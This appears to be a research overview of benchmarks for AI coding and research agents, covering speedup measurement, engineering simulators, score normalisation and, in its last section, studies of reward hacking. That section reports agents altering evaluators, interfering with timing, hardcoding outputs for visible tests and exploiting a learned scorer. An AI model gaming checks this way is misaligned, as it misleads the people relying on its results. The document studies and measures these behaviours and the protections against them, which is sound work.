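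PyTorch may be an arbitrary target, because the difficulty of beating it depends on how well optimized its code already is. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures solutions to 235 kernel problems, drawn from 124 AI models, against the limits of the hardware. An agent can then see how much improvement is still possible, even after its code is faster than every existing program.

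Agents have also done well against human competition. A team called SyFI (2026) won a kernel-writing contest at the MLSys conference in May with code written entirely by coding agents that used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The team chose the workflow, so people and agents share credit for the win, but the result shows that agents can write competitive kernels for recent hardware, work that usually takes an expert.

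### Five ways to make a program faster

A speedup alone doesn't show how the agent achieved it. For example, a program might have to take a list of n positions along a road and count the pairs less than one metre apart. The reference program, written in Python, compares every position with every other. An agent could make it faster in at least five ways.

| Source of the speedup | In this task | On a longer list |
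|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm | Sort the positions, then compare only near neighbours | The advantage grows |
| Compiled language | Make the same comparisons in C | The advantage stays about the same |
| Faster library | Call an existing routine that finds neighbours | Depends on the routine's algorithm |
| Looser precision | Store each position with fewer digits | Roughly constant, with some wrong counts |
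| Special treatment of the test inputs | Store the answer for the test list | No advantage on any other list |

For 1,000 positions, the reference makes 499,500 comparisons. The better algorithm sorts the list in roughly 10,000 steps, then finishes the count in about 2,000 more by moving two markers along the sorted list. If all steps take equally long, it is about 42 times faster than the reference. Suppose a C translation of the old algorithm is 50 times faster than the reference. The translation then runs faster than the better algorithm on this list. For a million positions, the translation is still 50 times faster than the reference, but the better algorithm is about 23,000 times faster.

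Only the better algorithm is clearly algorithm design, because it changes the procedure itself and would help in any programming language and on any computer. The translation is useful engineering, but it keeps the same procedure. With the library call, the agent selects someone else's algorithm rather than designing one. That can still take real insight, for instance when the agent recognises that a general optimisation problem is a simple shortest-path problem.

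Speedups from lower precision are harder to classify. Numerical analysts do design algorithms that calculate roughly at first and then correct the error, but switching on a format that PyTorch also offers requires no such design. Many GPU kernels are also hard to classify, since they perform the same arithmetic as before but arrange it so that the chip spends less time idle, waiting for data. Whether a kernel counts as an invention or as careful tuning depends on how clever the arrangement is.

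Special treatment of inputs can also be legitimate if the pattern it relies on holds in real use and not only in the test. If a firm's lists always arrive sorted, for example, a program should take advantage of that. GSO's instructions, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, tell the agent not to over-optimise for the specific inputs in the script and to make general improvements for that kind of use. Hidden tests help to enforce this, and *PerfAgent* (2026) points out that GSO has them while SWE-fficiency does not.

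Shetty and colleagues describe a GSO task given to OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, which was to speed up counting the frames in a TIFF image file. The original code loaded the frames one after another. Each frame's header contains the location of the next, so o4-mini wrote a program that jumped from header to header without decoding any pictures. This small algorithmic improvement made the work grow in proportion to the number of frames instead of its square, and the program ran about 4.2 times faster.

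Other attempts were much shallower. On a different image task, o4-mini only added compiler optimisation settings, though the project already used optimised builds. The human developer had rewritten the operation by hand to use the processor's special instructions. Asked to speed up a NumPy function, o4-mini wrapped it in new Python code for one-dimensional arrays and left the slow underlying code unchanged. The model solved 21% of the Python tasks but only 4% of those involving C or C++. The original GSO scores therefore depended heavily on whether a model could work in low-level languages, which is a software engineering skill.

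AlgoTune's headline number, like any plain speedup, combines all five sources. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which tested seven combinations of model and harness on 12 tasks, concludes that raw speedup is unreliable because large gains can come from measurement errors, shortcuts or overfitting to visible tests. Researchers can partly separate the sources by running the program on inputs of several sizes, comparing it with a baseline in the same language and precision, and testing it on a different kind of input. *KernelBench-Verified* applied two of these checks. The precision check mainly affected a group containing 21.2% of the problems, and the hidden tests exposed input-specific tricks on 11.6%. Few leaderboards publish such a breakdown, so a high score is good evidence that an agent can make code fast but much weaker evidence that it can invent algorithms.

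### Growth rates and the stopwatch

AI systems produced remarkable new algorithms in autumn 2026, but these would have earned little or no credit on a speed suite. They reduce how fast the number of steps grows with the input size, n. Computer scientists write O(n log n) for a number of steps that, for large n, is at most some constant times n log n. The notation leaves out the constant, which affects the running time that a speed suite measures.

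The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The standard method since 1965, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), takes about n log n steps for n samples. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results on 6 October, including algorithms that beat n log n for the Fourier transform and for multiplying integers. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) gives the new number of steps for the Fourier transform as n(log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 10⁻¹³.

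That exponent overturned a widely held belief about what was possible, but its effect on running time is tiny. For a million samples, log n is about 20 (in base 2), and 20 raised to the power 10⁻¹³ exceeds 1 by about three parts in ten trillion, so if the constant factors were equal, a year of such transforms would finish about nine microseconds sooner.

Cook wondered whether the small improvement would lead to a larger one. Seven weeks later, on 24 November, OpenAI proved that the transform can be computed in about n√(log n) operations and that no method in the standard model can do substantially better. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains the idea behind the faster method. It starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that uses only additions and subtractions. The method processes many inputs together. A polynomial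 of unusually low degree gives almost all the results correctly, and the method fixes the few errors, whose positions are known in advance.

The possible saving is now larger, though a stopwatch still might not register it. The new method replaces the factor of 20 in the last example with its square root, roughly 4.5. Maier therefore puts the greatest possible saving on a million samples at four to five times, before constants. Suppose each step of the formula costs C times as much in the new method as in the FFT. The new method wins only if

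C · n√(log n) < n log n, which means √(log n) > C, or n > 2^(C²).

With C = 10, the signal would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) samples, more than any computer could store. OpenAI's paper gives no explicit constant. The model also counts only arithmetic operations, not data movement, which takes much of the time in real programs. Programmers call such algorithms "galactic", and *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) applies the word to most of the recent AI discoveries.

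Matrix multiplication has a similar history. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had reached about n^2.371. In October OpenAI published a method with the exponent 9/4, or 2.25, which several mathematicians have since re-proved in their own ways. In November OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

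For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is 1,000 times as large as n^2.25. But the new method would still be slower than the schoolbook one if its constant factor were more than 1,000 times larger, and Maier expects no change in practical computing. Matrix multiplication is among the operations that take up most of a transformer's running time, so even a modest speedup would be valuable. A kernel benchmark would reward a 10% speedup but not the better exponent.

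These discoveries are much stronger evidence of algorithm design than any leaderboard of speedups. But they came from OpenAI's mathematical research and don't show that the agents on AlgoTune or GSO find new algorithms when given a slow program. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects people who understand the ideas to find some eventually.

The November lower bounds are even further from what a speed suite can measure, because they apply to every possible method in the model and a suite can time only existing programs. They also replace an estimated optimum with a proven one. For these two problems, agents can still reduce the constants and the time spent moving data, but they cannot lower the exponents any further.

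## Engineering and machine-learning research tasks

Programming contests and speed suites score the agent's program itself, while other benchmarks score what the program produces, such as a battery charging plan or a trained model. In these other benchmarks, the score comes from a simulator or a training run, and doing well requires some knowledge of batteries or machine learning as well as coding ability.

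### Engineering against a simulator

The 47 tasks in *Frontier-Eng*, released in April 2026, fall into five areas:

- computing and quantum information (10 tasks), such as writing a memory allocator or shortening a quantum circuit;
- operations research (9), mostly factory schedules and stock levels;
- robotics, control and energy (8), such as the gait of a four-legged robot;
- optics and communications (10), such as holograms and the sharing of a fibre-optic cable between users;
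- physical science and engineering design (10), such as finding the lightest tower that can bear a given load.

One of the energy tasks is to charge a lithium-ion cell quickly. The agent writes a plan with several constant-current stages and chooses the charge level at which each stage ends. A high current saves time, but it heats the cell and raises its voltage. It can also cause lithium plating, where metal builds up on an electrode and damages the cell. A simulator calculates the cell's chemistry, temperature and ageing under the plan. A plan is invalid if it breaks a safety limit on voltage, temperature, plating or degradation. The score of a valid plan combines charging time with degradation, peak temperature and voltage.

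The starting plan has four cautious stages and scores 71.3. In a harness called OpenEvolve, Claude Opus 4.6 quickly replaced it with a six-stage plan that used higher currents and scored 120.8. Its stated reason was that a nearly empty cell is still well below its voltage limit. In another harness, ShinkaEvolve, the same model used its whole budget adjusting the end points of the cautious stages and finished at 87.6.

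The data-centre task puts a price on most mistakes instead of forbidding them. The agent writes a controller for computing jobs, cooling and a battery, and the simulator runs it for eight days in each of four scenarios. The score for a scenario is

max(0, 100·√(0.85c + 0.15w) − 5d − 0.5u)

Here c and w are the fractions of carbon emissions and water that the controller saves compared with doing nothing, d is the number of computing jobs it drops, and u is the number it finishes late. A controller that saves 10% of the carbon and 5% of the water scores 30.4, or 25.4 if it also drops one job. The square root makes small savings look large, since a weighted saving of 1% scores 10 points and one of 9% scores 30. The best model in the main comparison scored 30.2, which would correspond to a weighted saving of about 9% if it dropped no jobs. A manager who expects to lose a customer for each dropped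 job would want a different formula, and might prefer a different controller.

### Ranks and raw scores

*Frontier-Eng* gave nine models 100 attempts at each task in OpenEvolve, ranked them on every task and averaged the ranks. GPT-5.4 came first with an average rank of 3.54, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63. Its first place depends on a rerun. GPT-5.4 averaged 5.68 in its original run, but *Frontier-Eng* reran this one model and used the new results.

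Average ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. In one optics task, all nine models scored between 0.8417 and 0.8421, yet their ranks ran from 2 to 9. On an attention kernel, GPT-5.4 scored 150 times as much as the runner-up but ranked only one place higher. Its raw scores were uneven across tasks. It was best on 24 but never improved on the starting solution on seven.

Some of those scores need an audit. On a task that involves predicting protein levels in single cells from gene activity, GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1, while seven of the other eight models never improved on the starting score of 0.547. Biological measurements are noisy, so a flaw in the evaluator or access to the answers seems more likely than perfect prediction.

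Comparing agents only with other language models also leaves out the algorithms engineers already use. In *Agentic Optimization* (2026), agents chose and configured classical search algorithms for engineering design problems. Three agents beat the strongest single algorithm overall, but the agents based on Gemini and Claude did worse than that algorithm.

### More attempts, smaller gains

*Frontier-Eng* ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for 500 attempts on every task to measure how scores grow with the number of attempts. The frequency of new best results fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the attempt number. The improvements also got smaller, with the k-th improvement on a task about 1/k as large as the first.

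Under the first rule, going from 10 attempts to 100 yields roughly as many improvements as going from 100 to 1,000. Under the second rule, later improvements are smaller. The median task had seven improvements, and if their sizes follow this rule exactly, the first supplies 39% of the total gain and the seventh about 6%. Attempts beyond the first 50 to 100 added almost nothing. The rules fit the data fairly well, but they come from one model in one harness, and a stronger model might keep finding large improvements for longer.

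On ten tasks, the same model scored 9% lower with 256 attempts split into 16 separate series of 16 than with all 256 in one series. This does not necessarily contradict ALE-Agent's success in programming contests, where writing 30 variants at a time brought the largest gain. ALE-Agent kept building on its best program so far, whereas each separate series here started again from the original solution.

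The best size of change also depends on the model. Claude gained from large rewrites on the battery task, but GPT-OSS-120B often broke its memory allocator when it rewrote the whole program. It scored 53 out of 100 with whole-program rewrites in OpenEvolve and 86 with smaller changes in ShinkaEvolve. Claude scored 97 in both frameworks.

### Whether agents learn from earlier attempts

In *OPT-BENCH* (May 2026), Li and colleagues ran each model with and without a record of its earlier attempts. The comparison distinguishes learning from the rise in score that can come simply from having 20 attempts.

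Twenty of the benchmark's 30 tasks are machine-learning tasks from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. The agent writes a program that predicts, for example, house prices or demand for rental bicycles, and is told how accurate its predictions are. The other ten are NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that finds the best answer quickly on every large case. The agent must write out the answer itself, such as the order in which to visit the points of a network, instead of writing a program to search for it. A checker then returns the score or an error message, for instance that the route visits a point twice.

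The table gives the number of tasks on which the version with a record did better after 20 steps. The last row pools the results of all 19 models.

| Model | Machine learning (of 20) | NP-hard (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 4 |
| Grok 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6 | 8 |
| All 19 models | 62% | 57% |

Li and colleagues conclude that feedback helps agents much more on machine-learning tasks than on NP-hard problems. They explain that an agent can tell from a change in accuracy whether its solution is improving, but not from the feedback "invalid route". When a round trip had one broken link, models often discarded the whole route, whereas a person would repair the link.

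GPT-4o fits this account well, but the pooled figures differ by only five percentage points. Many individual results could also be due to chance, since a fair coin would give 14 or more wins out of 20 about 6% of the time. On the NP-hard problems, some reasoning models had few errors to learn from because they produced no invalid answers even without a record. The smallest models did worse on the machine-learning tasks with a record than without one, perhaps because long error reports confused them.

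All these models are old by December 2026 standards, and Li and colleagues note that they couldn't afford to include GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5. The results show that a record of past attempts doesn't automatically help, but they don't measure how well current agents use one.

### Rewriting a training algorithm

In a Kaggle task the agent usually picks a known learning method and tunes it. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, gave agents the method itself to improve. Each of their ten tasks consists of a starting model and a research repository, the code that trains or modifies it. An attempt has four steps:

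1. For four hours the agent works on one B300, a powerful Nvidia GPU. It can change any of the training code, run experiments and consult a cheap proxy metric as often as it likes.
2. It submits its source code. Models that it trained during the four hours don't count.
3. The researchers run the code from scratch in a fresh environment, for up to 12 hours.
4. A fixed evaluator, which the agent could never use, scores up to three of the latest saved versions of the model. The best of them counts.

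The repository's original code also goes through the last two steps, as the baseline. Because of the rerun, a method that produced a good model once by luck has to do so again. The rerun also limits what the agent can submit. In a related test, described on Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the agent has ten hours on one H100, an older GPU, to improve a small language model by any method and with any training data.

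Chi and colleagues tested 29 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, with one attempt per task. The last column shows the number of attempts that beat the original code, excluding ties at the published precision.

| Task | Final measure | Original | Best agent | Attempts that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 72 image models into one | Accuracy | 0.686 | 0.701 | 28 |
| Remove 70% of a language model's weights | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 27 |
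| Make a model forget certain facts | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 | 24 |
| Train on people's preferences | Instructions followed | 0.424 | 0.622 | 22 |
| Learn the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban | Puzzles solved | 0.170 | 1.00 | 17 |
| Train an image generator by reward | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 17 |
| Generate molecules | Prediction error (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 11 |
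| Train a model to judge answers | Correct preferences, % | 74.9 | 77.1 | 8 |
| Teach a small model from a large one | Contest mathematics solved | 0.436 | 0.449 | 5 |
| Fine-tune a model on code | Coding problems solved | 0.127 | 0.138 | 2 |

Agents improved on the original code most often in the first two tasks, where that code does no training. Removing weights in a single pass greatly increases perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. One submission reversed much of that increase by training the reduced model to imitate the complete one. This is a good solution, though part of the gain comes from hours of computing that the original code didn't use.

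The submissions with perfect scores on Sokoban replaced the original code's trial-and-error learning with imitation. They generated puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to copy those moves. The rules allowed this, but it produces a better Sokoban player without improving trial-and-error learning, and it wouldn't help on a problem for which nobody can compute the best move.

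On the bottom two tasks, even the best agents gained only about one percentage point, which could be noise because each combination had only one attempt.

Chi and colleagues also used a language model to classify the code changes. Of 263 submissions with a recognisable change, 253 altered how long the training ran or how often it saved the model. The original Sokoban code trains for 46 minutes although the rules allow 12 hours, so longer training may explain some of the improvements. Only 122 submissions changed how the model learns, for example through a new objective or update rule. These submissions scored higher on average, but stronger agents made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the higher scores.

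### How much survived the final scoring

The agents could consult the proxy freely, yet 124 of the 290 attempts did worse than the original code. Nineteen of these produced no usable model. The other 105 ran but scored lower, which suggests that gains on the proxy often failed to carry over, although an agent may sometimes have submitted code that had shown no gain on the proxy. The final scores alone don't show how large the lost gains were.

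In the averaging task, the proxy is accuracy on 2,000 of the 10,000 images in the final test. One agent measured 68.8% on the proxy for a plain average of the 72 models and 70.25% for its best method, a gain of 1.45 percentage points. On the final test, the submissions that produced a model gained between 0.6 and 1.5 points, so much of the proxy gain seems to have carried over.

Gains don't always survive, even when the proxy closely resembles the final measure. In the task of judging answers, the proxy consists of 512 of the 2,985 comparisons in the final test, yet only eight attempts succeeded. The proxy is less similar in the task of teaching a small model from a large one, where attempts are developed on a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500 and finally tested on questions from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. Only five attempts at that task beat the original.

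In the image task, the agent trains the generator against an automatic aesthetic scorer, and the final measure applies the same scorer to new images. Scorers of this type usually learn from human ratings between 1 and 10, so the best attempt's score of 17.7 probably came more from exploiting the scorer than from making images people would find beautiful. The gain held up in the final measure because hidden test cases can't correct a flaw in the scorer itself.

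Each of the 140 tasks in *MLS-Bench* (2026) has at least three evaluation settings, which can differ in dataset, environment or model size. Testing across them can reveal methods that work in only one setting. The benchmark also limits model size on tasks where an agent could otherwise win by building a bigger model.

### One score for unlike tasks

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) introduced a widely used way to combine measures that have no common unit, such as perplexity, puzzles solved and aesthetic ratings. The benchmark consists of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers. The agent gets the data and 24 hours on one GPU, but no starting code, and has to build a model that competes with the best published result.

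The normalised score first measures how far a result is from the best possible value, on a logarithmic scale:

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

It then places the result between two anchors:

NS = (φ(s) − φ(s_worst)) / (φ(s_pub) − φ(s_worst))

Here s_opt is the perfect score, s_worst is the worst result of any agent in any run, and s_pub is the best published result. The worst run and any run without a valid result get 0. The best published result gets 1, and an agent that beats it scores above 1.

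Suppose the measure is accuracy, so s_opt is 1, and the worst run reached 0.50 and the best paper 0.90. An agent with 0.80 has φ = 0.699, compared with 0.301 for the worst run and 1 for the best paper. Its normalised score is (0.699 − 0.301) / (1 − 0.301), or 0.57. Without the logarithm it would be 0.75. The score is lower with the logarithm because halving the errors adds the same amount to φ at any level, and the agent still makes twice as many errors as the published method.

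Using a logarithm in the scoring can change the size of a lead considerably. Lupidi and colleagues compared harnesses that always build on the best solution so far with harnesses that follow a single line of work. On the five easiest tasks, the first kind scored 0.67 and the second 0.41 with the logarithm, but 0.80 and 0.79 without it. The five easiest tasks may differ slightly between the two scoring methods.

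The anchors also determine how much each task counts. In an invented example, agent A has accuracies of 0.80 and 0.60 on two tasks, and agent B has 0.70 and 0.75. At first, the worst run is 0.50 and the best published result is 0.90 on both tasks.

| Anchors | A's average | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.354 | 0.374 | B |
| A third agent scores 0.10 on the second task | 0.469 | 0.450 | A |
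| A new paper also reports 0.99 on the first task | 0.302 | 0.357 | B |

The lead changes twice although neither A nor B has a new result. The third agent's poor run stretches the scale on the second task, which shrinks B's advantage there. The new paper then stretches the scale on the first task, which shrinks A's advantage. Fixing the anchors in advance prevents these changes, but the ranking still depends on where the anchors are set.

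The logarithm also fails at a perfect score, where the distance to the optimum is zero and φ is infinite. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports an infinite average on a task about what pronouns refer to, where at least one run reached 100%. It notes that such results usually come from unfair solutions. A single suspicious run can therefore make the average infinite, whatever the other runs score, unless the formula caps φ.

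Chi and colleagues use a scale with fixed anchors, where 0 is a model with no knowledge of the task, 0.1 is the original code and 1 is a perfect result. The average attempt scored 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.250. These scores look poor partly because the top of the scale is unattainable. On the weight-removal task, a score of 1 requires a perplexity of 1, which would mean predicting every word of an unseen text with certainty.

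In one *AIRS-Bench* task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, an agent reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with a published result of 90.5%. This scores above 1 on Lupidi and colleagues' scale. It would score only 0.35 on Chi and colleagues' scale if the published method were used in place of the original code.

Benchmarks can also award medals. According to *RRSI* (2026), *Frontier-Eng* now sets the gold, silver and bronze thresholds for each task at the three best results from a fixed earlier collection. A submission earns 1 for gold, 0.67 for silver or 0.33 for bronze. Extreme scores can't dominate the average under this system, but if one of the threshold results came from gaming the task, every honest agent scored later would lose credit.

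### What beating a published result means

Lupidi and colleagues first tested 14 agents, which used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. These agents beat the published result in at least one run on four of the 20 tasks, and the best agent had an average score of 0.40. By August 2026, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues had reached 0.729 with a newer open-weight model and a better harness (*AI Research Preference Models*).

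The wins show solid practical skill more than invention. On the sentence task, the published method used one language model, while the agent trained two and combined their answers, which is a standard technique. On another task, the agent trained a newer model than the one in a 2020 paper. A published record can be easy to beat when few researchers have worked on the task recently.

Records set under active competition are better evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. As of April 2026, contestants had recently credited four contributions to AI agents. One idea from the contest, an optimiser called Muon, has since helped to train large models outside the contest, such as Kimi K2. However, METR warns that agents may have seen relevant ideas in their training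 data, so a new record does not necessarily rest on a new idea.

### The choices people made beforehand

These benchmarks are good evidence that agents can improve a working design step by step, within limits that a simulator or a fixed training budget enforces. For the battery plan, the agent needed to know where the cell could safely take more current, as well as how to code.

As in the programming contests, people had already chosen the problems. Lupidi and colleagues prepared about 100 tasks and kept 20, each with a dataset, a metric and a result to beat. Researchers often have to decide first whether a question is worth a year of effort, and none of these scores measures how well an agent makes that decision.

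Agents do make smaller choices of this kind. In the experiment by Foster and colleagues, the agent proposed 15 changes at a time, and a language model chose which one to run. This raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, and letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729. The system matched its earlier 24-hour result in about 15 hours, and saving more than a third of the time on expensive experiments is useful in any laboratory. However, the system was still choosing between answers to a question that someone else had set.

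Agents sometimes build measuring tools too. On the averaging task, one agent cut the time to test a combination of models from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds. It also checked one of its shortcuts against a measure it had been given and found that the shortcut didn't rank the candidates reliably. Deciding whether the measure itself is the right one is harder, as the aesthetic scorer shows. An agent that stopped at a score of 8 because the pictures had begun to look strange would have ranked below the one that reached 17.7, despite showing better judgement.

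## How often agents cheat the scoring program

In the image task, agents could exploit the aesthetic scorer without breaking a rule. In other tests, agents have copied hidden answers, altered the measurement or written programs that work only on the visible test cases. Researchers' estimates of how often this happens range from 0% to 84%, and both of those figures are for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.

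### OpenAI's o3 in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports an early measurement of how often OpenAI's o3 cheated on two collections of tasks. On HCAST, a set of software tasks often scored only as pass or fail, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. In one case of cheating, on a kernel task, o3's program interfered with the timing and returned an answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

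METR suggests several reasons for the difference. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the harness was different.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. In a small replication published by BlueDot, o3 cheated in all ten runs, and clearer instructions didn't help. Adding one line that threatened disqualification reduced the cheating to three of ten runs. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that the cheating rate can change with the wording of the prompt.

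METR searched for cheating in two ways. On RE-Bench, people checked runs with suspiciously high scores, and on HCAST, they checked runs that a language model had flagged as suspicious. METR also tried both searches on runs by an older model. Both found the same two cases, but the high-score search found one that the language model missed, and the language model found two that the high-score search missed. Both may also have missed other cases, so the 0.7% is best read as a minimum.

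### Visible gains that disappear

Researchers can also measure gaming without reading transcripts, by comparing the score an agent sees with one hidden from it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study from the company Weco AI, labels an attempt as reward hacking if the visible score improves and the hidden one doesn't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study in full.

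The agents worked for 100 steps on each of two kinds of task:

- In 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench, the visible score was the speedup of the kernel on its own. The hidden score was the training speed of complete AI models that used the kernel.
- In ten problems from *ALE-Bench*, the visible score came from a limited set of inputs and the hidden score from the full set.

| Model | Kernel tasks | Contest problems |
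|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Claude had the highest cheating rate on kernels and the lowest on contest problems, so these figures don't support a general ranking of models by honesty. The contest figures are also imprecise, with an uncertainty of 19 percentage points for Gemini.

The problem grew as the agents kept optimising. On the kernel tasks, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a hidden gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps. This is probably because the harness selects candidates by their visible score, so a candidate that exploits the measurement displaces candidates that don't, and later steps build on it.

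The researchers also tested whether agents could keep themselves from gaming the scoring program. In four of the five configurations, the agent sometimes reviewed its own history for signs of gaming, and the harness added any warning to later prompts. The rates below are averages over the three models.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernel tasks | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
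| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The drop when 15% of steps were reviewed may be partly luck, since reviewing 10% or 20% didn't help. Reviewing each new best score helped on kernels but made things worse on contest problems.

Comparing the scores needs no judge, but it doesn't distinguish cheating from honest failure. A faster kernel speeds up only its own share of a training run, so ordinary variation in timing can easily hide an honest gain. If the hidden measurement comes out slightly slow, the honest kernel counts as a hack. On the contest problems, "hacking" means overfitting to the visible inputs, which human contestants also do by accident.

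Zhao and colleagues looked at the causes more closely in *SpecBench*, where agents build 30 larger programs, such as databases and operating systems. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check them in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. The researchers read the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, the parts worked separately but not together.

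In one extreme exception, an agent asked to write a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions instead submitted a table of stored outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the harness selected the table because its visible score was higher.

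Showing agents more of the tests had mixed results as a remedy. When tests of combined features were added to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Selecting on hidden scores looks more promising. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let an agent rewrite a harness for eight days and kept a rewrite only if it improved results on hidden data. They then tested the harness on 38 combinations of kernel and training task, a kind of work not used in the selection. The hacking rate was 55% (21 combinations) with the original harness and 32% (12 combinations) with the new one. It was 39% with a harness that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The new harness includes a reminder in every coding prompt that hidden data decide the score. This may have helped,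 but Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes lowered the rate.

### Locking the evaluator

Hidden data offer no protection if the agent can edit the program that computes the final score. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi and colleagues) avoided this by scoring a fresh run with an evaluator that the agents could never use. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what happens when the evaluator is one of the files the agent can change. Its tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences.

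The researchers began with scripted attacks meant both to alter the evaluator and to read the test data during training. Each protection stopped only the attack it was designed for.

| Protection | Altering the evaluator | Reading test data in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Score comes from an untouched copy of the evaluator | Fails | Succeeds |
| Test data blocked during training | Succeeds | Fails |
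| Both protections | Fails | Fails |

Atinafu and Cohen next ran agents with an ordinary instruction to improve the score. These agents tried to alter the evaluator in about half of their runs and never opened the test data. With a locked evaluator, none of the attempts affected the score. The median running time rose by 25 to 31%. For a control agent that changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute most of the increase to the extra rounds of evaluation that active agents trigger.

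The 50% rate means little, partly because it counts any edit to the evaluation program, even one that only changes how it reports a result. The rate also combines two versions of the agent, one of which might have edited the evaluator nearly every time and the other almost never. The models were TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, and TinyLlama in particular is far weaker than the models on current leaderboards. The result about locking is more useful because, whatever the model, an agent can't change a score by editing a file that the scoring process never reads.

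### Reinforcement learning and difficulty

Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, including any exploit that passes the tests. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, looked for this effect in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement.

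DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did the same tasks, such as cleaning data and tracing faults through logs. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four groups of tasks. The comparison is still observational, because the models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning.

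Other developers' models show the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, while the company's reasoning models ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%, with o3 the highest. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0%, although its training also included some reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to cheating, at least on tasks of this difficulty.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's increase is too small to be significant on its own, but the pattern across models is clear. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones. This is a problem for objective-scored benchmarks because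 their designers deliberately choose hard problems.

Thaman removed access to unnecessary files, protected the scoring process, randomised intermediate outputs and checked each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Apparently the agents could usually complete the tasks honestly when the exploits were blocked.

### Audits of public benchmarks

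For leaderboards, the more practical question is how many of the published successes are real. In 2025 GSO's team used GPT-5 to audit the code agents had written for its suite of speed tasks from real software projects. For each attempt, GPT-5 received the tests, the human expert's change, the agent's change and written criteria. It judged each attempt several times, and the team used the majority verdict.

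GPT-5 flagged 30% of attempts as hacks on average. Correctness tests rejected some of these, but hacks that passed the tests still made up 18% of all attempts, and 30% of o3's. GSO also requires solutions to reach 95% of the expert's speedup, which removed most of the remaining hacks and left between 1% and 5%.

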